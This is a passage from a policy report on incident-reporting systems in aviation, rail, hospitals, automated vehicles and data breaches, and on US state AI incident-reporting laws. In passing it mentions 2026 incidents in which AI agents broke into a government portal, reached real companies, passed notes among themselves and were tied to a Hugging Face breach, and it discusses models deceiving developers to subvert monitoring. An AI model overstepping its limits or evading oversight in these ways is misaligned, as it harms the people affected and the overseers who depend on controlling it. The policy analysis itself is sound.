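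If the report points to a hazard, NASA sends an alert to whoever can fix it, such as an airport or the FAA. NASA can't order a repair, so the recipient decides what to do. Analysts also use the reports for research, a monthly newsletter and a public database, which held about 220,500 reports in September 2022. The programme doesn't cover accidents or crimes. If someone reports one anyway, NASA passes the report to the authorities with the reporter's name still on it.

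The pilot gets two kinds of protection. A federal regulation bars the FAA from using her report, or anything derived from it, to take action against her. And if the FAA learns of her mistake in some other way, for instance from a controller, an FAA circular promises that it will not fine her or suspend her licence, provided that:

- she broke the rule inadvertently;
- the event did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that she was unqualified or incompetent;
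- the FAA has not found her in violation of its rules in the previous five years;
- she can prove that she sent the report within 10 days of the violation, or of learning about it.

The FAA may still record a violation. Its promise also doesn't bind her airline, which remains free to discipline her.

### What the reports have produced

NASA has received more than 2.3 million reports and now generally gets over 10,000 a month. In February 2026 it received 8,846, including 4,695 from airline and air taxi pilots and 266 from controllers. It issued 36 alerts that month, about one for every 250 reports. Thirteen of the alerts concerned airports.

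One documented result is the sterile cockpit rule of 1981, which bars airline crews from non-essential conversation and tasks during take-off, landing and other flight below 10,000 feet. NASA credits ASRS with "considerable" input. The rule was also a response to a 1974 airliner crash near Charlotte, where the crew had chatted through the approach. Reports from other crews can show whether a distraction identified in one accident investigation is common. NASA acknowledges that nobody can know how many accidents ASRS has prevented.

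### The same design on the railways

American railways also have compulsory reporting. Railroads must report deaths immediately by telephone and send the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) monthly reports of injuries and of accidents that cause damage above a set amount ($11,300 in 2022). In 2007 the FRA added a voluntary programme, the Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS), modelled on ASRS. NASA has processed C3RS reports since 2010.

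*Better Communication of Safety Information Could Improve the Close Call System* (2022), a report by the US Congress's audit agency, GAO, found that 23 of nearly 800 American railroads took part in C3RS in August 2022, the figure most often cited for the programme. These members were about 3 per cent of railroads, but they employed about 27,000 of the 117,000 workers who could have been eligible, or 23 per cent, because they included large passenger railroads such as Amtrak. None of the seven largest freight railroads, known as Class I, belonged.

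| | ASRS | C3RS |
|---|---|---|
| Who can report | Anyone | Covered employees of member railroads |
| Company's consent | Not needed | Signed agreement with the FRA |
| Protection from | FAA fines and licence suspensions | The railroad's own discipline, loss of certification and FRA enforcement |
| Usual time limit | 10 days | 3 working days |
| Who decides on a fix | The FAA and others who receive alerts | The railroad, on the advice of a team from management, unions and the FRA |

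The differences in the table may explain why the two systems fared so differently. Pilots can write to NASA without their airline's agreement, and the airline keeps its power to discipline them. A railroad has to sign an agreement that gives up part of that power, so the company that would lose power can refuse to take part.

GAO asked 14 railroads why they were not taking part in the programme. The sample is too small to represent the industry, but it includes all seven Class I railroads. Ten of the 14, including those seven, said they already had internal reporting systems. Six objected to the protection from discipline, and three of them feared that employees would report incidents just to escape punishment. Five thought the information would arrive too late, because NASA normally waits at least 30 days before passing a report on, to make the reporter harder to identify. Five doubted that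 the system was confidential. One small railroad said it had so few staff and incidents that colleagues could probably guess who had written a report.

The FRA answered most of these objections. It said the programme had never had a known breach of confidentiality, and NASA screens each report within five days so that it can warn a railroad of an urgent danger. The FRA also noted that internal systems generally don't share what they learn with other railroads. Similarly, the airline whose plane nearly hit the mountain in 1974 had an internal system, but it didn't warn other airlines.

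Publicity and a serious accident have not persuaded most Class I railroads to join the programme. By 2024 the FRA had followed GAO's recommendation to tell the wider industry more about the programme's findings and successes. In March 2023, a month after a derailment in East Palestine, Ohio, released toxic chemicals, all the Class I railroads promised to join. Two of them, BNSF and Norfolk Southern, began partial trials. CBS News' *Railroad companies fail to join safety program after toxic Ohio derailment* reported that railroads considered the programme cumbersome and no better than their own. Federal Railroad Administration's *Qualification and Certification of Locomotive Engineers and Conductors* (2026) explains that the agency disbanded a working group on C3RS in March 2025 because it expected little from further meetings. The agency's current list, Federal Railroad Administration's *Participating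 Railroads*, had 21 entries in August 2026. The only Class I railroad among them was Norfolk Southern, which was still running a pilot.

In April 2026 the Federal Railroad Administration wrote one of the programme's protections into its permanent rules. A member railroad may not revoke an engineer's or conductor's certification over a close call that the programme has accepted. Many events are excluded, including those involving any injury, costly damage, a release of hazardous material, a deliberate violation, or the prohibited use of alcohol, drugs or a personal phone. Previously each railroad needed a waiver to offer this protection, but the agency had never refused one. The new rule therefore saves paperwork but does not remove the main reason railroads stay out. An opinion article in Trains magazine, *Class I railroads must join confidential close call reporting system*, complains that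 the agency has not yet required those railroads to join.

A reporting programme that requires each company's consent can evidently still attract companies if they benefit from joining. Aviation has a second voluntary programme, the Aviation Safety Action Program, which, like C3RS, covers only employees of companies that have signed up. In a letter printed with GAO's report, Amtrak's chief safety officer said that the FAA had successfully given airlines better incentives to take part, and asked the FRA to do the same.

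### What happens inside a railroad that joins

The programme seems to help its members. PropertyCasualty360 (2025) reports studies in which the programme reduced their accidents by roughly 20 per cent. Some of that reduction may reflect which railroads join, because those willing to give up disciplinary power may already take safety more seriously. In GAO's interviews, seven of eight members said that reports had revealed problems they didn't know about. One freight railroad learned that its trains were exceeding a temporary speed limit and took steps to stop the speeding.

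But members also complained about the reports. One read only "I was speeding", which gave the review team no useful detail. NASA said that 73 per cent of reports needed a follow-up call and that it reached the employee in only 60 per cent of those cases. One small railroad had received a single report in about three years, which was not enough to show any pattern.

The Federal Railroad Administration's *Formative Evaluation of a Class I Railroad C3RS Pilot Demonstration* (2026) describes a trial at three terminals of one large railroad. Employees doubted that the railroad would keep its promises of confidentiality and protection. The trial's planned length of 12 months probably added to their doubts, because the railroad had dropped earlier safety schemes after a year. Each terminal had its own review team, and the teams rarely shared what they learned. One team corrected outdated terminology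 that had caused a safety problem. When the evaluators asked, its members agreed that other terminals probably had the same problem, but they hadn't proposed a wider fix. OpenAI had a similar failure in 2026, when one team's observation in May didn't reach the people who restarted the tests in July.

### Hospitals and the harm that nobody reports

Many American hospitals also have two reporting channels. State laws require them to report the most serious events to a health agency. California, for example, gives hospitals five days to do so, or 24 hours if the danger is ongoing. For other events, a 2005 federal law lets hospitals send confidential reports to patient safety organisations, which analyse them for lessons. Plaintiffs generally can't obtain those reports for a lawsuit, though they can obtain the patient's medical record.

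This legal protection probably matters a lot to physicians. Wei and Heim cite a survey by Harper and Helmreich (2005) in which 72 per cent of physicians said they would be more likely to report an incident if the law barred the report from being used in court. Their actual behaviour may differ from their answers.

Most of what hospital staff report is minor. Mansouri and colleagues (2016) found that 82 per cent of reported incidents harmed nobody and fewer than 1 per cent caused major harm. Wei and Heim also cite an estimate by Shojania and colleagues (2001) that near misses may be up to 300 times as common as harmful events, which resembles Heinrich's disputed ratio for factory accidents. But Mansouri's study counted only reported incidents. If staff are more willing to report a harmless slip than a serious error, the true share of serious events is higher.

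Other researchers have measured underreporting by searching patients' records for signs of harm and checking whether anyone had reported it. Classen and colleagues (2011) examined 795 records from three American hospitals and found 393 harmful events, of which the hospitals' voluntary reporting systems had recorded four. The inspector general of the US health department used a similar approach with a national sample of Medicare patients. The resulting report, *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), estimated that staff had not reported 86 per cent of harmful events. In most of these cases, staff had not thought they needed to report the event.

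Fear of punishment is therefore only one reason incidents go unreported. People also can't report harm they don't recognise, even with legal protection. CSET also found that voluntary reporting in healthcare missed incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare.

Under-reporting on this scale isn't inevitable. Dolbeer (2015), which Wei and Heim cite, estimated that the FAA received reports of 91 per cent of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife. A bird strike often leaves visible evidence and is rarely the pilot's fault, and several groups of people may notice it. Air traffic staff supplied 7 per cent of the reports in the FAA's database and added details to another 7 per cent.

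### Comparing nine industries

Wei and Heim presented a comparison at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence in 2026 that covered nine industries with well-established reporting: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They drew seven dimensions from the literature on these industries and on AI governance, then used them to classify individual reporting systems from each industry. The dimensions are purpose, the people involved, the type of incident (safety, security or rights), closeness to harm, legal duty, anonymity, and what the recipient does with a report.

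Wei and Heim found that near misses usually go to voluntary systems, often the same ones that take reports of actual harm. They also found agreement in the literature they reviewed that nobody should be punished for reporting their own near miss. Mandatory reports usually go to a regulator. One reason to keep the body that collects reports separate from the regulator is that people report more frankly. Another, according to Wei and Heim, is that a regulator may prefer not to hear about problems if many reports would make its own oversight look poor.

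The method can show which designs exist, but not which work best. Wei and Heim deliberately picked industries with strong reporting systems, so the comparison includes few failures. They also did not weigh the costs of reporting against its benefits. C3RS is the most informative exception, because it shows that companies still need a reason to join a system even when a separate collector helps people trust it. C3RS kept NASA as a neutral collector, but the large freight railroads stayed out. One of them objected that an FRA inspector sits on the team that reviews the reports.

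### What carries over to AI

Wei and Heim doubt that aviation's voluntary system suits AI. They point out that AI developers compete fiercely and are reluctant to share technical details, and that the industry has almost no unions, which help run some of aviation's programmes. A general-purpose model can also cause harm in many industries at once.

Reporters' identities would also be harder to protect in AI. NASA can hide one pilot among the thousands who write to it each month, but only a handful of companies train frontier models. Engineers at a rival company could often guess the source of a report from the tools or behaviour it described. Managers at the developer could guess as well, since perhaps five people there saw the event. The small railroads had the same worry. A reporting system for AI incidents would have to rely less on hiding the reporter's identity and more on forbidding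 retaliation.

Pilots also have a personal reason to report their mistakes, which AI engineers lack. The FAA can suspend a pilot's licence, and its promise not to do so if she reports a mistake is valuable because a controller may have seen it. If she thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the FAA will find out and suspend her for 30 days, reporting saves her an average of 12 days of suspension. If the chance were only 2 per cent, reporting would save her about half a day, and she might not bother. AI engineers have no licence to lose, and often nobody outside the company can see what happened in a test. A regulator's promise of leniency would therefore do little to get these events reported.

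An engineer who reports an incident risks losing her job or being sued for breaking a confidentiality agreement. Only her employer or the law can remove those risks, and employers rarely volunteer to, as the example of the large freight railroads shows. If lawmakers want a confidential channel for AI, they should let employees report without their company's consent, as ASRS does and C3RS does not. The law would have to protect those employees from retaliation, and the recipient would need strong security, because a report might describe an unfixed flaw or an unreleased model.

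Such a channel might have helped in 2026. If someone on the OpenAI team that saw agents using a message board in late May had reported it to a neutral agency, the agency could have asked other developers whether they had seen anything similar, weeks before the breach of Hugging Face. But that would have depended on the employee realising that the message board was worth reporting, and most hospital staff in the inspector general's study failed at that step. The agency would also need to act faster than NASA does on the railways, because a month's delay is long when developers change their models and tests often.

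Aviation's lessons are easy to share because many airlines fly the same aircraft into the same airports, so one repair can protect all of them. Frontier models differ more, and a fix for one may not work for another, or even for its own successor. Lessons should be more useful to other developers when they concern things that developers have in common, such as package servers, test designs and outside testing firms. The faulty set-up that let Gemini reach real companies in May is an example, because the firm that ran the test also worked for Google's competitors.

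The separation between collector and regulator is worth copying if someone else can act on what the collector learns. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) suggests that existing regulators could deal with some of the risks a reporting system uncovers, without new AI-specific powers. For the most serious events, aviation also has the NTSB, which can investigate without an airline's invitation. AI has no equivalent, so a serious failure that is reported voluntarily might be investigated only by the developer.

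Researchers discovered how much hospital staff left out of incident reports only because they could compare the reports with patients' records. AI developers could make such omissions easier to measure, because they can keep far more complete records of what their agents did. Each year, an outside auditor could take a random sample of agent transcripts, look for control incidents and near misses, and check how many appear in the company's incident log and in its reports to others. The auditor would need safeguards for users' data and a way to recognise incidents that the company's monitors had missed. The audit would provide an estimate of how much each developer fails to report, which neither a voluntary channel nor a legal duty can supply by itself.

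## What compulsory reporting of vehicle crashes and data breaches produced

Since 2021, companies have had to report certain crashes involving automated driving to the US road-safety regulator. State laws dating back to 2003 require companies to tell people when someone has taken their personal information. Both duties cover embarrassing events that a company may be the first to learn about, and both have been in force long enough to show what a legal duty changes.

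### Which crashes companies must report

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigates vehicle defects and can order recalls. Before 2021, it learned little about automation from carmakers' routine reports. According to NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026), the reports came once a quarter, left out fatal crashes unless someone had alleged a defect, and didn't identify which cars had automated systems. Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021) reported that the agency issued its Standing General Order in June 2021 to 108 companies, including carmakers, software developers and ride services.

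NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect on 16 June 2025, covers self-driving systems, which do all the driving in at least some conditions, and Level 2 driver-assistance systems, which steer and control speed but require a human to keep watching the road. A company must report a crash on a public road if the system was in use during the crash or the 30 seconds before it, and if the crash meets one of the thresholds below.

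| Result of the crash | Self-driving system | Driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag deploys, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist | Within 5 days | Within 5 days |
| A vehicle needs towing | Within 5 days | No report on this ground alone |
| Property damage above $1,000 | By the 15th of the next month | No report |
| Lesser damage, if the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved | By the 15th of the next month | No report |

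The reporting period starts when the company receives notice of the crash from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, even if it hasn't verified the facts. A carmaker therefore can't wait until it has finished investigating to report, whereas OpenAI did after its agent broke into Australia's Medicare portal.

Before the 2025 amendments, companies had one day to report a crash that killed someone, sent someone to hospital or involved a pedestrian or cyclist. They complained that the deadline kept staff on call every weekend and made errors more likely. NHTSA agreed to extend it to five days, partly because its own follow-up often began several days later. It also noted that most companies contacted it directly about particularly serious crashes before filing the form. The amendments also ended the requirements to file duplicate reports, monthly reports from companies with no crashes,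 and reports of many minor collisions.

In May 2026 NHTSA decided to keep the order unchanged. The current order expires in April 2028, and the agency plans to make it a permanent regulation. Most of the 14 public comments supported an extension, and Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* called mandatory reporting "essential". But NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) rejected requests to require reports of near misses, mileage data or independent verification. The agency argued that reporting near misses would add to the burden and that verification would delay the reports.

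The burden of crash reporting is fairly small. NHTSA expects 110 companies to file about 9,600 reports a year at two hours each, or about 19,200 hours of work, down from 31,300 under the previous version. This would cost the average company about $22,000 a year. The agency estimates that its staff can review three-quarters of the reports in 15 minutes each, or roughly 1,800 hours in total, which is about one full-time job. These figures weaken the Frontier Model Forum's argument that a broad reporting duty would overwhelm the authority. However, crashes are much more uniform than the misbehaviour of AI agents, so an AI regulator would probably need more time for each report.

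### From reports to recalls

According to NHTSA, the driver-assistance reports have informed "numerous" investigations. In October 2024, for example, the agency began investigating about 2.4 million Teslas after finding four reports of crashes in which the company's Full Self-Driving system was in use and fog, dust or sun glare had reduced visibility. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian. The police in each place would have learned little from a single crash, but NHTSA, with all four reports, could see what the crashes had in common. An incident log similarly lets a company see what incidents reported by different teams have in common.

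NHTSA also opened an investigation into Waymo's robotaxis in May 2024, after they hit objects such as gates and chains. The agency learned of some of these collisions from reports filed under the order. A year later Waymo recalled the software in about 1,200 vehicles.

It is much harder to show that the order has prevented crashes. NHTSA also uses consumer complaints and press reports, so it might have found some of these defects without the order, though later. Because the order took effect nationwide at once, researchers can't compare places with and without it.

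### Why the crash counts mislead

NHTSA publishes the reports every month, but the public can't safely use them to rank companies, because companies don't have to report how many vehicles they have on the road or how far those vehicles drive. In the first release, in June 2022, Tesla accounted for 273 of the 392 crashes involving driver assistance. Without data on fleet size and mileage, this count couldn't show that Tesla's system was unusually dangerous, though many readers took it as evidence that it was.

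Manufacturers also differ in how many of their crashes they find out about. Some receive crash data from their cars almost immediately, while others may learn of a crash only if the owner contacts them and mentions that the system was on. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a company may report more crashes simply because it has better data.

Suppose two carmakers' vehicles drive the same distance. The first carmaker has 100 reportable crashes and learns of 95 through data its vehicles send automatically. The second has 300 but depends on customers to call, and learns of 60. The second files fewer reports even though its vehicles crash three times as often. It has still complied with the order, which doesn't require companies to seek out further details about a crash.

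AI developers differ in the same way. The developer that monitors its agents most closely will probably report the most control incidents, and if a regulator published only the counts, the press would treat that developer as the least safe. Developers would then have a reason to monitor less. A regulator could partly avoid this by publishing each company's incidents together with its number of agent runs and the share of those runs it monitors.

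NHTSA says it does not collect mileage because the order exists to give early warning of defects, and it can ask for mileage once it investigates. That makes sense for the agency, but everyone else has to rely on what companies choose to publish. Waymo publishes its mileage. Kusano and colleagues (2025), most of whom work for the company, used it to calculate crash rates over 56.7 million miles without a human driver, and found far fewer injury crashes than human drivers would be expected to have. The comparison is valuable, but a company with worse results would be less likely to volunteer the same data.

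Companies can also ask NHTSA to keep three parts of a report confidential: the version of the system, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash. In 2025 Tesla used this option to withhold the written accounts of its robotaxi crashes. A reader could see that a crash had happened but not what the car had done, which is the part other developers could learn from.

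### What Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but hit her and stopped with her underneath. It failed to detect her there, so it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise's leaders knew about the dragging by the next morning. More than 100 employees had heard about it before the company met officials that day, according to findings published by Cruise from the law firm Quinn Emanuel. In a video call with NHTSA, employees described the crash but did not mention the dragging. They had chosen to let the "video speak for itself", according to the law firm's report, quoted in Fortune (2024). They tried to show a recording, but technical problems stopped the part with the dragging from playing.

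That afternoon Cruise filed its one-day report. The form called for a description of events before, during and after the crash, but Cruise left out the dragging, both there and in its follow-up report of 11 October. NHTSA's *Consent Order* dates the first report that included it to 3 November.

However, NHTSA already had the complete video, because Cruise had sent it on 3 October, before filing the report. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (2023), which licenses driverless cars, stated that the footage it saw on 3 October ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned of the later movement from another agency. A spokesperson told CalMatters (2023) that the other agency was NHTSA. The department obtained the full recording on 13 October and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October.

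Regulators discovered the omission because one of them had evidence that didn't depend on Cruise's written account and spoke to another. With only the form, NHTSA would have had a report of an unlucky collision caused by a human driver.

Cruise stopped its driverless service nationwide, and in November it recalled all 950 of its cars to update their software, as Newsday reported. Its chief executive resigned that month, and the company then laid off 900 people, about a quarter of its staff. In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million fine and to report its mileage and traffic violations regularly. It had reviewed its earlier reports and added missing details to four of them. California's utilities regulator, which also licenses robotaxi services, settled with Cruise for a fine of $112,500.

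In November 2024 Cruise accepted a $500,000 criminal fine. Prosecutors agreed to suspend the charge for three years if the company cooperated and improved its compliance, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California. The prosecutors credited Cruise for publishing its internal investigation and sharing confidential legal documents.

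The evidence that Cruise meant to deceive anyone is mixed. Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise had hired, found no intentional deceit, according to SiliconANGLE (2024). A company determined to hide the dragging probably wouldn't have sent the video. But ten months after that finding, Cruise admitted to a charge of providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence an investigation. Perhaps its staff were willing to let regulators find out about the dragging but didn't want to put it in writing themselves, an omission that a duty to report is meant to prevent.

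The fines were small for a subsidiary of General Motors. NHTSA can currently penalise a company up to $27,874 for each day that a required report is missing or incomplete. Cruise's first report was incomplete for 31 days and its second for 23, which at that rate comes to about $1.5 million. NHTSA did not explain how it arrived at its figure, but on this calculation a daily penalty is modest when a company corrects its reports within weeks. Losing its permits hurt Cruise far more. It would probably have suffered some of that damage even if it had reported candidly, since the California DMV had also concluded that the cars were unsafe.

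Still, the written form gave prosecutors specific requirements to enforce. OpenAI's first public statement about the Hugging Face breach also left out facts, but no official form had required them, so holding the company to account was much harder.

### Data breach laws, one state at a time

California's breach notification law, the first in the country, took effect in July 2003. Its value became clear in early 2005, when the data broker ChoicePoint disclosed that criminals posing as customers had bought personal records from it. The company at first notified about 35,000 people, all in California, the only state that required notice. After a public outcry, it notified roughly 110,000 more in other states. Those states soon began passing similar laws, and in 2018 Alabama became the last to do so.

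A typical law applies when an unauthorised person acquires a resident's name together with a sensitive detail, such as a social security or bank account number. The company must then notify the resident without unreasonable delay or within a fixed period. California had no fixed period until January 2026, when it set one of 30 days. Most states exempt encrypted data. Many also let a company withhold notice if it concludes that the breach is unlikely to harm anyone, and some require it to notify the state's attorney general as well.

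Because states adopted these laws in different years, researchers can compare states that had a law with those that didn't yet. In an invented example, two states each have 100 identity theft complaints per 100,000 residents. The rate then rises to 108 in the state that adopts a law and to 115 in the state that doesn't. If the first state's rate would otherwise have risen to 115 too, the law reduced complaints by about 6 per cent. Comparing only the first state's rates before and after the law would miss this reduction, because complaints rose.

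Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti applied this reasoning to all the states in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (2011). They estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1 per cent on average, using complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009 and adjusting for lasting differences between states and for national trends. In an earlier version with data only up to 2006, they found no statistically significant effect.

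The true effect could be larger. A company that improves its security to avoid notifying Californians also protects its customers in Nevada, which narrows the gap between states with and without a law. Notices may also prompt victims to check their accounts and report thefts they would otherwise have missed, which makes the law look less effective. But states that adopted a law may have been fighting identity theft in other ways at the same time, which could make the law look more effective. The possible benefit was limited because corporate breaches caused at most about 35 per cent of the identity thefts whose cause was known.

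Aniket Kesari's *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (2023) separates the laws by what they require. Kesari used the same federal complaints over a longer period, starting in 2000. He compared each group of states that adopted a provision with other states, weighted to match the group's complaint rates before adoption. This avoids a weakness of older methods, which can use states that already have a law as a baseline for states that adopt one later.

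Requiring companies to notify consumers of breaches had little effect on identity theft complaints, and giving consumers a right to sue also had little effect. Requiring companies to notify a state regulator as well reduced complaints by about 10 per cent. Laws with no exemption for low-risk breaches increased complaints by about 4 per cent.

If the 10 per cent figure is right, it matters for AI because it suggests that companies respond more to a regulator's attention than to their customers'. But Kesari still measured complaints rather than thefts, and complaints also rise for unrelated reasons, such as the wave of fraudulent unemployment claims in 2020. States that added a duty to notify the regulator often changed other parts of their laws at the same time, so the effect of that duty is hard to isolate. *More Than a Suspect* (2020), by Fabio Bisogni and Hadi Asghari, used different statistical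 methods on data from 2005 to 2017 and also found only a slight reduction from having a law.

### Security spending and unread letters

A notification law could reduce harm by making companies spend more on security, or by helping victims protect themselves. There is limited evidence for both effects.

In 2007, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, interviewed seven security executives, who reported that data breach disclosure laws had brought security more attention and resources within their companies. Seven people are too few to represent American business, and security executives have an interest in crediting a law that enlarges their budgets. In *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Increase Firms' Investment in Securing Their Digital Infrastructure?* (2019), Raviv Murciano-Goroff examined the software on companies' web servers and found that California's law led companies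 there to run slightly newer versions. Newer software usually has fewer known flaws, but it is only one small part of security.

Companies may also invest in whatever exempts them from the duty to report, such as encryption. *Encryption and the Loss of Patient Data* (Miller and Tucker, 2011) found that American hospitals using encryption did not have fewer publicised data losses, and had more losses from internal fraud and missing equipment. Hospitals with earlier problems may have been keener to adopt encryption, so the study doesn't prove that encryption made anyone careless. But an AI law that exempted developers with a particular safeguard could similarly encourage them to install it and neglect other risks.

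Many people who receive a notice use it. *Consumer Attitudes Toward Data Breach Notifications and Loss of Personal Information* (2016), by Lillian Ablon and colleagues, reports a RAND survey of about 2,000 American adults, 26 per cent of whom recalled receiving a notice in the previous year. Of those, 62 per cent accepted an offer of free credit monitoring, and only 11 per cent stopped dealing with the company. If so few customers leave, companies have little reason to improve for fear of losing them, which fits Kesari's finding that telling consumers achieved little by itself.

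Many people never learn that their data has leaked. Peter Mayer and colleagues (2021) showed 413 people breaches that had exposed their email addresses, and the participants had not known about 74 per cent of the breaches. Some of these probably fell outside the notification laws, and some notices may have looked like junk mail.

Researchers often call this notification fatigue, meaning that people stop reading warnings when they receive too many. Kesari's result for laws that include low-risk breaches is consistent with this, since people might miss an important notice among many trivial ones. But the same result could mean that more notices lead more people to check their accounts and file complaints. The evidence supports notifying the public only about events above a certain severity. It gives weaker support for exempting minor events from reports to a regulator, whose staff's job includes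 reading them.

Notices also often lack the information other companies need. The Identity Theft Resource Center, a non-profit that tracks American breaches, found that in the first half of 2025 companies left the method of attack out of roughly two-thirds of their notices. Victims can manage without that detail, but without it security teams at other companies can't check for the same weakness. The laws have created a public record of thousands of breaches that companies might otherwise have kept quiet, but much of that record has too little detail to learn from.

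### Catching a false or missing report

In 2016, hackers took data on 57 million people from Uber, including the driving licence numbers of about 600,000 American drivers. State laws required the company to notify the drivers. Instead, Uber paid the hackers $100,000 and had them sign agreements that falsely stated they had taken no data. The breach became public a year later, after a new chief executive learned of it. In 2018 Uber paid $148 million to settle with all 50 states and the District of Columbia. A jury later convicted its former security chief, Joe Sullivan, of obstructing a federal investigation and concealing a crime, and a judge sentenced him to three years' probation.

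Uber's settlement was about 70 times as large as Cruise's fines, and Sullivan's conviction showed other executives that they could be personally liable. Penalties on that scale probably make companies more honest. But the penalties available in 2016 didn't deter Uber, and enforcement depends on someone discovering the breach, which in Uber's case was exposed only after a change of leadership.

Crashes are easier to detect from outside a company than data breaches or some AI incidents. NHTSA checks companies' reports against police records, press stories and complaints, and another driver or a hospital often knows what happened. The agency can also spot late reports, and in August 2025 it opened an inquiry into why Tesla had submitted many reports months after the crashes. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed. When a database is stolen, there may be no sign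 of it outside the company until someone tries to sell the data. If an AI agent escapes its limits during a test, people outside the company may never find out.

A duty to report AI incidents would therefore need more than the threat of a fine. If a developer had to preserve the agent's activity records and submit them with its written account, the regulator could check the account against the records, as NHTSA could check Cruise's account against its video.

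## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require AI developers to report their most serious incidents, but a report can be a few sentences long and need not include activity records. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect in January 2027. California's law was the only one of the three in force during the incidents of 2026. Reports under it are confidential, and none about those incidents has become public.

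### Who must report, to whom and by when

The duty to report falls on frontier developers, which the laws define as companies that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Every frontier developer must report, but the states can fine only the large ones for failing to. The duty doesn't cover models trained with less computing power, however capable they are. The enacted text of SB 53, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), only encourages developers to report incidents involving those models.

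| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The emergency management agency and the attorney general |
| Usual deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after determining that it occurred, or after learning enough to reasonably believe so | 72 hours after learning enough to reasonably believe that it occurred |
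| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | 24 hours, to a suitable authority |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| First yearly summary | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 | By 1 January 2029 |

The New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* contain the rules that start in 2027. In all three states, the official form covers the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The developer doesn't have to name the affected party, explain the cause or supply the agent's records. It may amend the report when it learns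 more, but the reporting rules don't require it to. OpenAI's email to Services Australia was apparently wrong about whether its agent had taken credentials, and a similar mistake in a state report could go uncorrected.

Each law exempts these reports from public records requests. Officials may forward them to other parts of government, although CalMatters points out that California's legislators may receive copies that omit details companies consider trade secrets. The reporting rules don't require anyone to warn the affected party or other developers.

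The fines are small relative to the companies' revenue, since $1 million is less than 0.2 per cent of what a large frontier developer takes in each year. The fines also don't grow with each day of delay, whereas a carmaker that withholds a crash report from NHTSA can owe more than $1 million after 36 days. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty. Victims can't sue under New York's act, according to IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk. Illinois has a similar rule.

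Illinois's audit requirement could help uncover incidents that developers failed to report. From 2028, large developers must pay for a yearly independent audit of their safety frameworks, the published documents that describe how they manage catastrophic risk. Each framework must cover how the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, so an auditor could check whether the developer looks for them. California's lawmakers dropped a similar requirement from SB 53 before passing it.

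The California and Illinois laws also protect some employees who report concerns without their employer's consent. A developer may not punish staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents for telling the attorney general or a federal authority about a violation of the law, or about a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to employees who use it. But an engineer who saw agents leaving each other notes in May 2026 would have struggled to show a specific and substantial danger, and her job might not have qualified her for protection.

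### The four kinds of critical safety incident

The three states use the same definition, which appears for New York in the New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2026). A critical safety incident is any of the following:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs), changes them or removes them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
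2. A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's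 share price doesn't count as property damage.

The first three categories require actual harm, which leaves out some alarming events. If a foreign intelligence service stole the weights of the world's most capable model, the developer would not have to report the theft under the first category unless someone was hurt as a result. Similarly, an agent could escape its developer's control for a month without triggering the third category if it harmed no one. The 24-hour deadline also applies only to events that meet the definition.

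This is hard to reconcile with the California legislature's stated reasons for the law. The legislature wrote in its findings that timely reports would inform authorities of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety", but only the fourth category can cover a risk that is still emerging.

### Applying the definition to the Hugging Face breach

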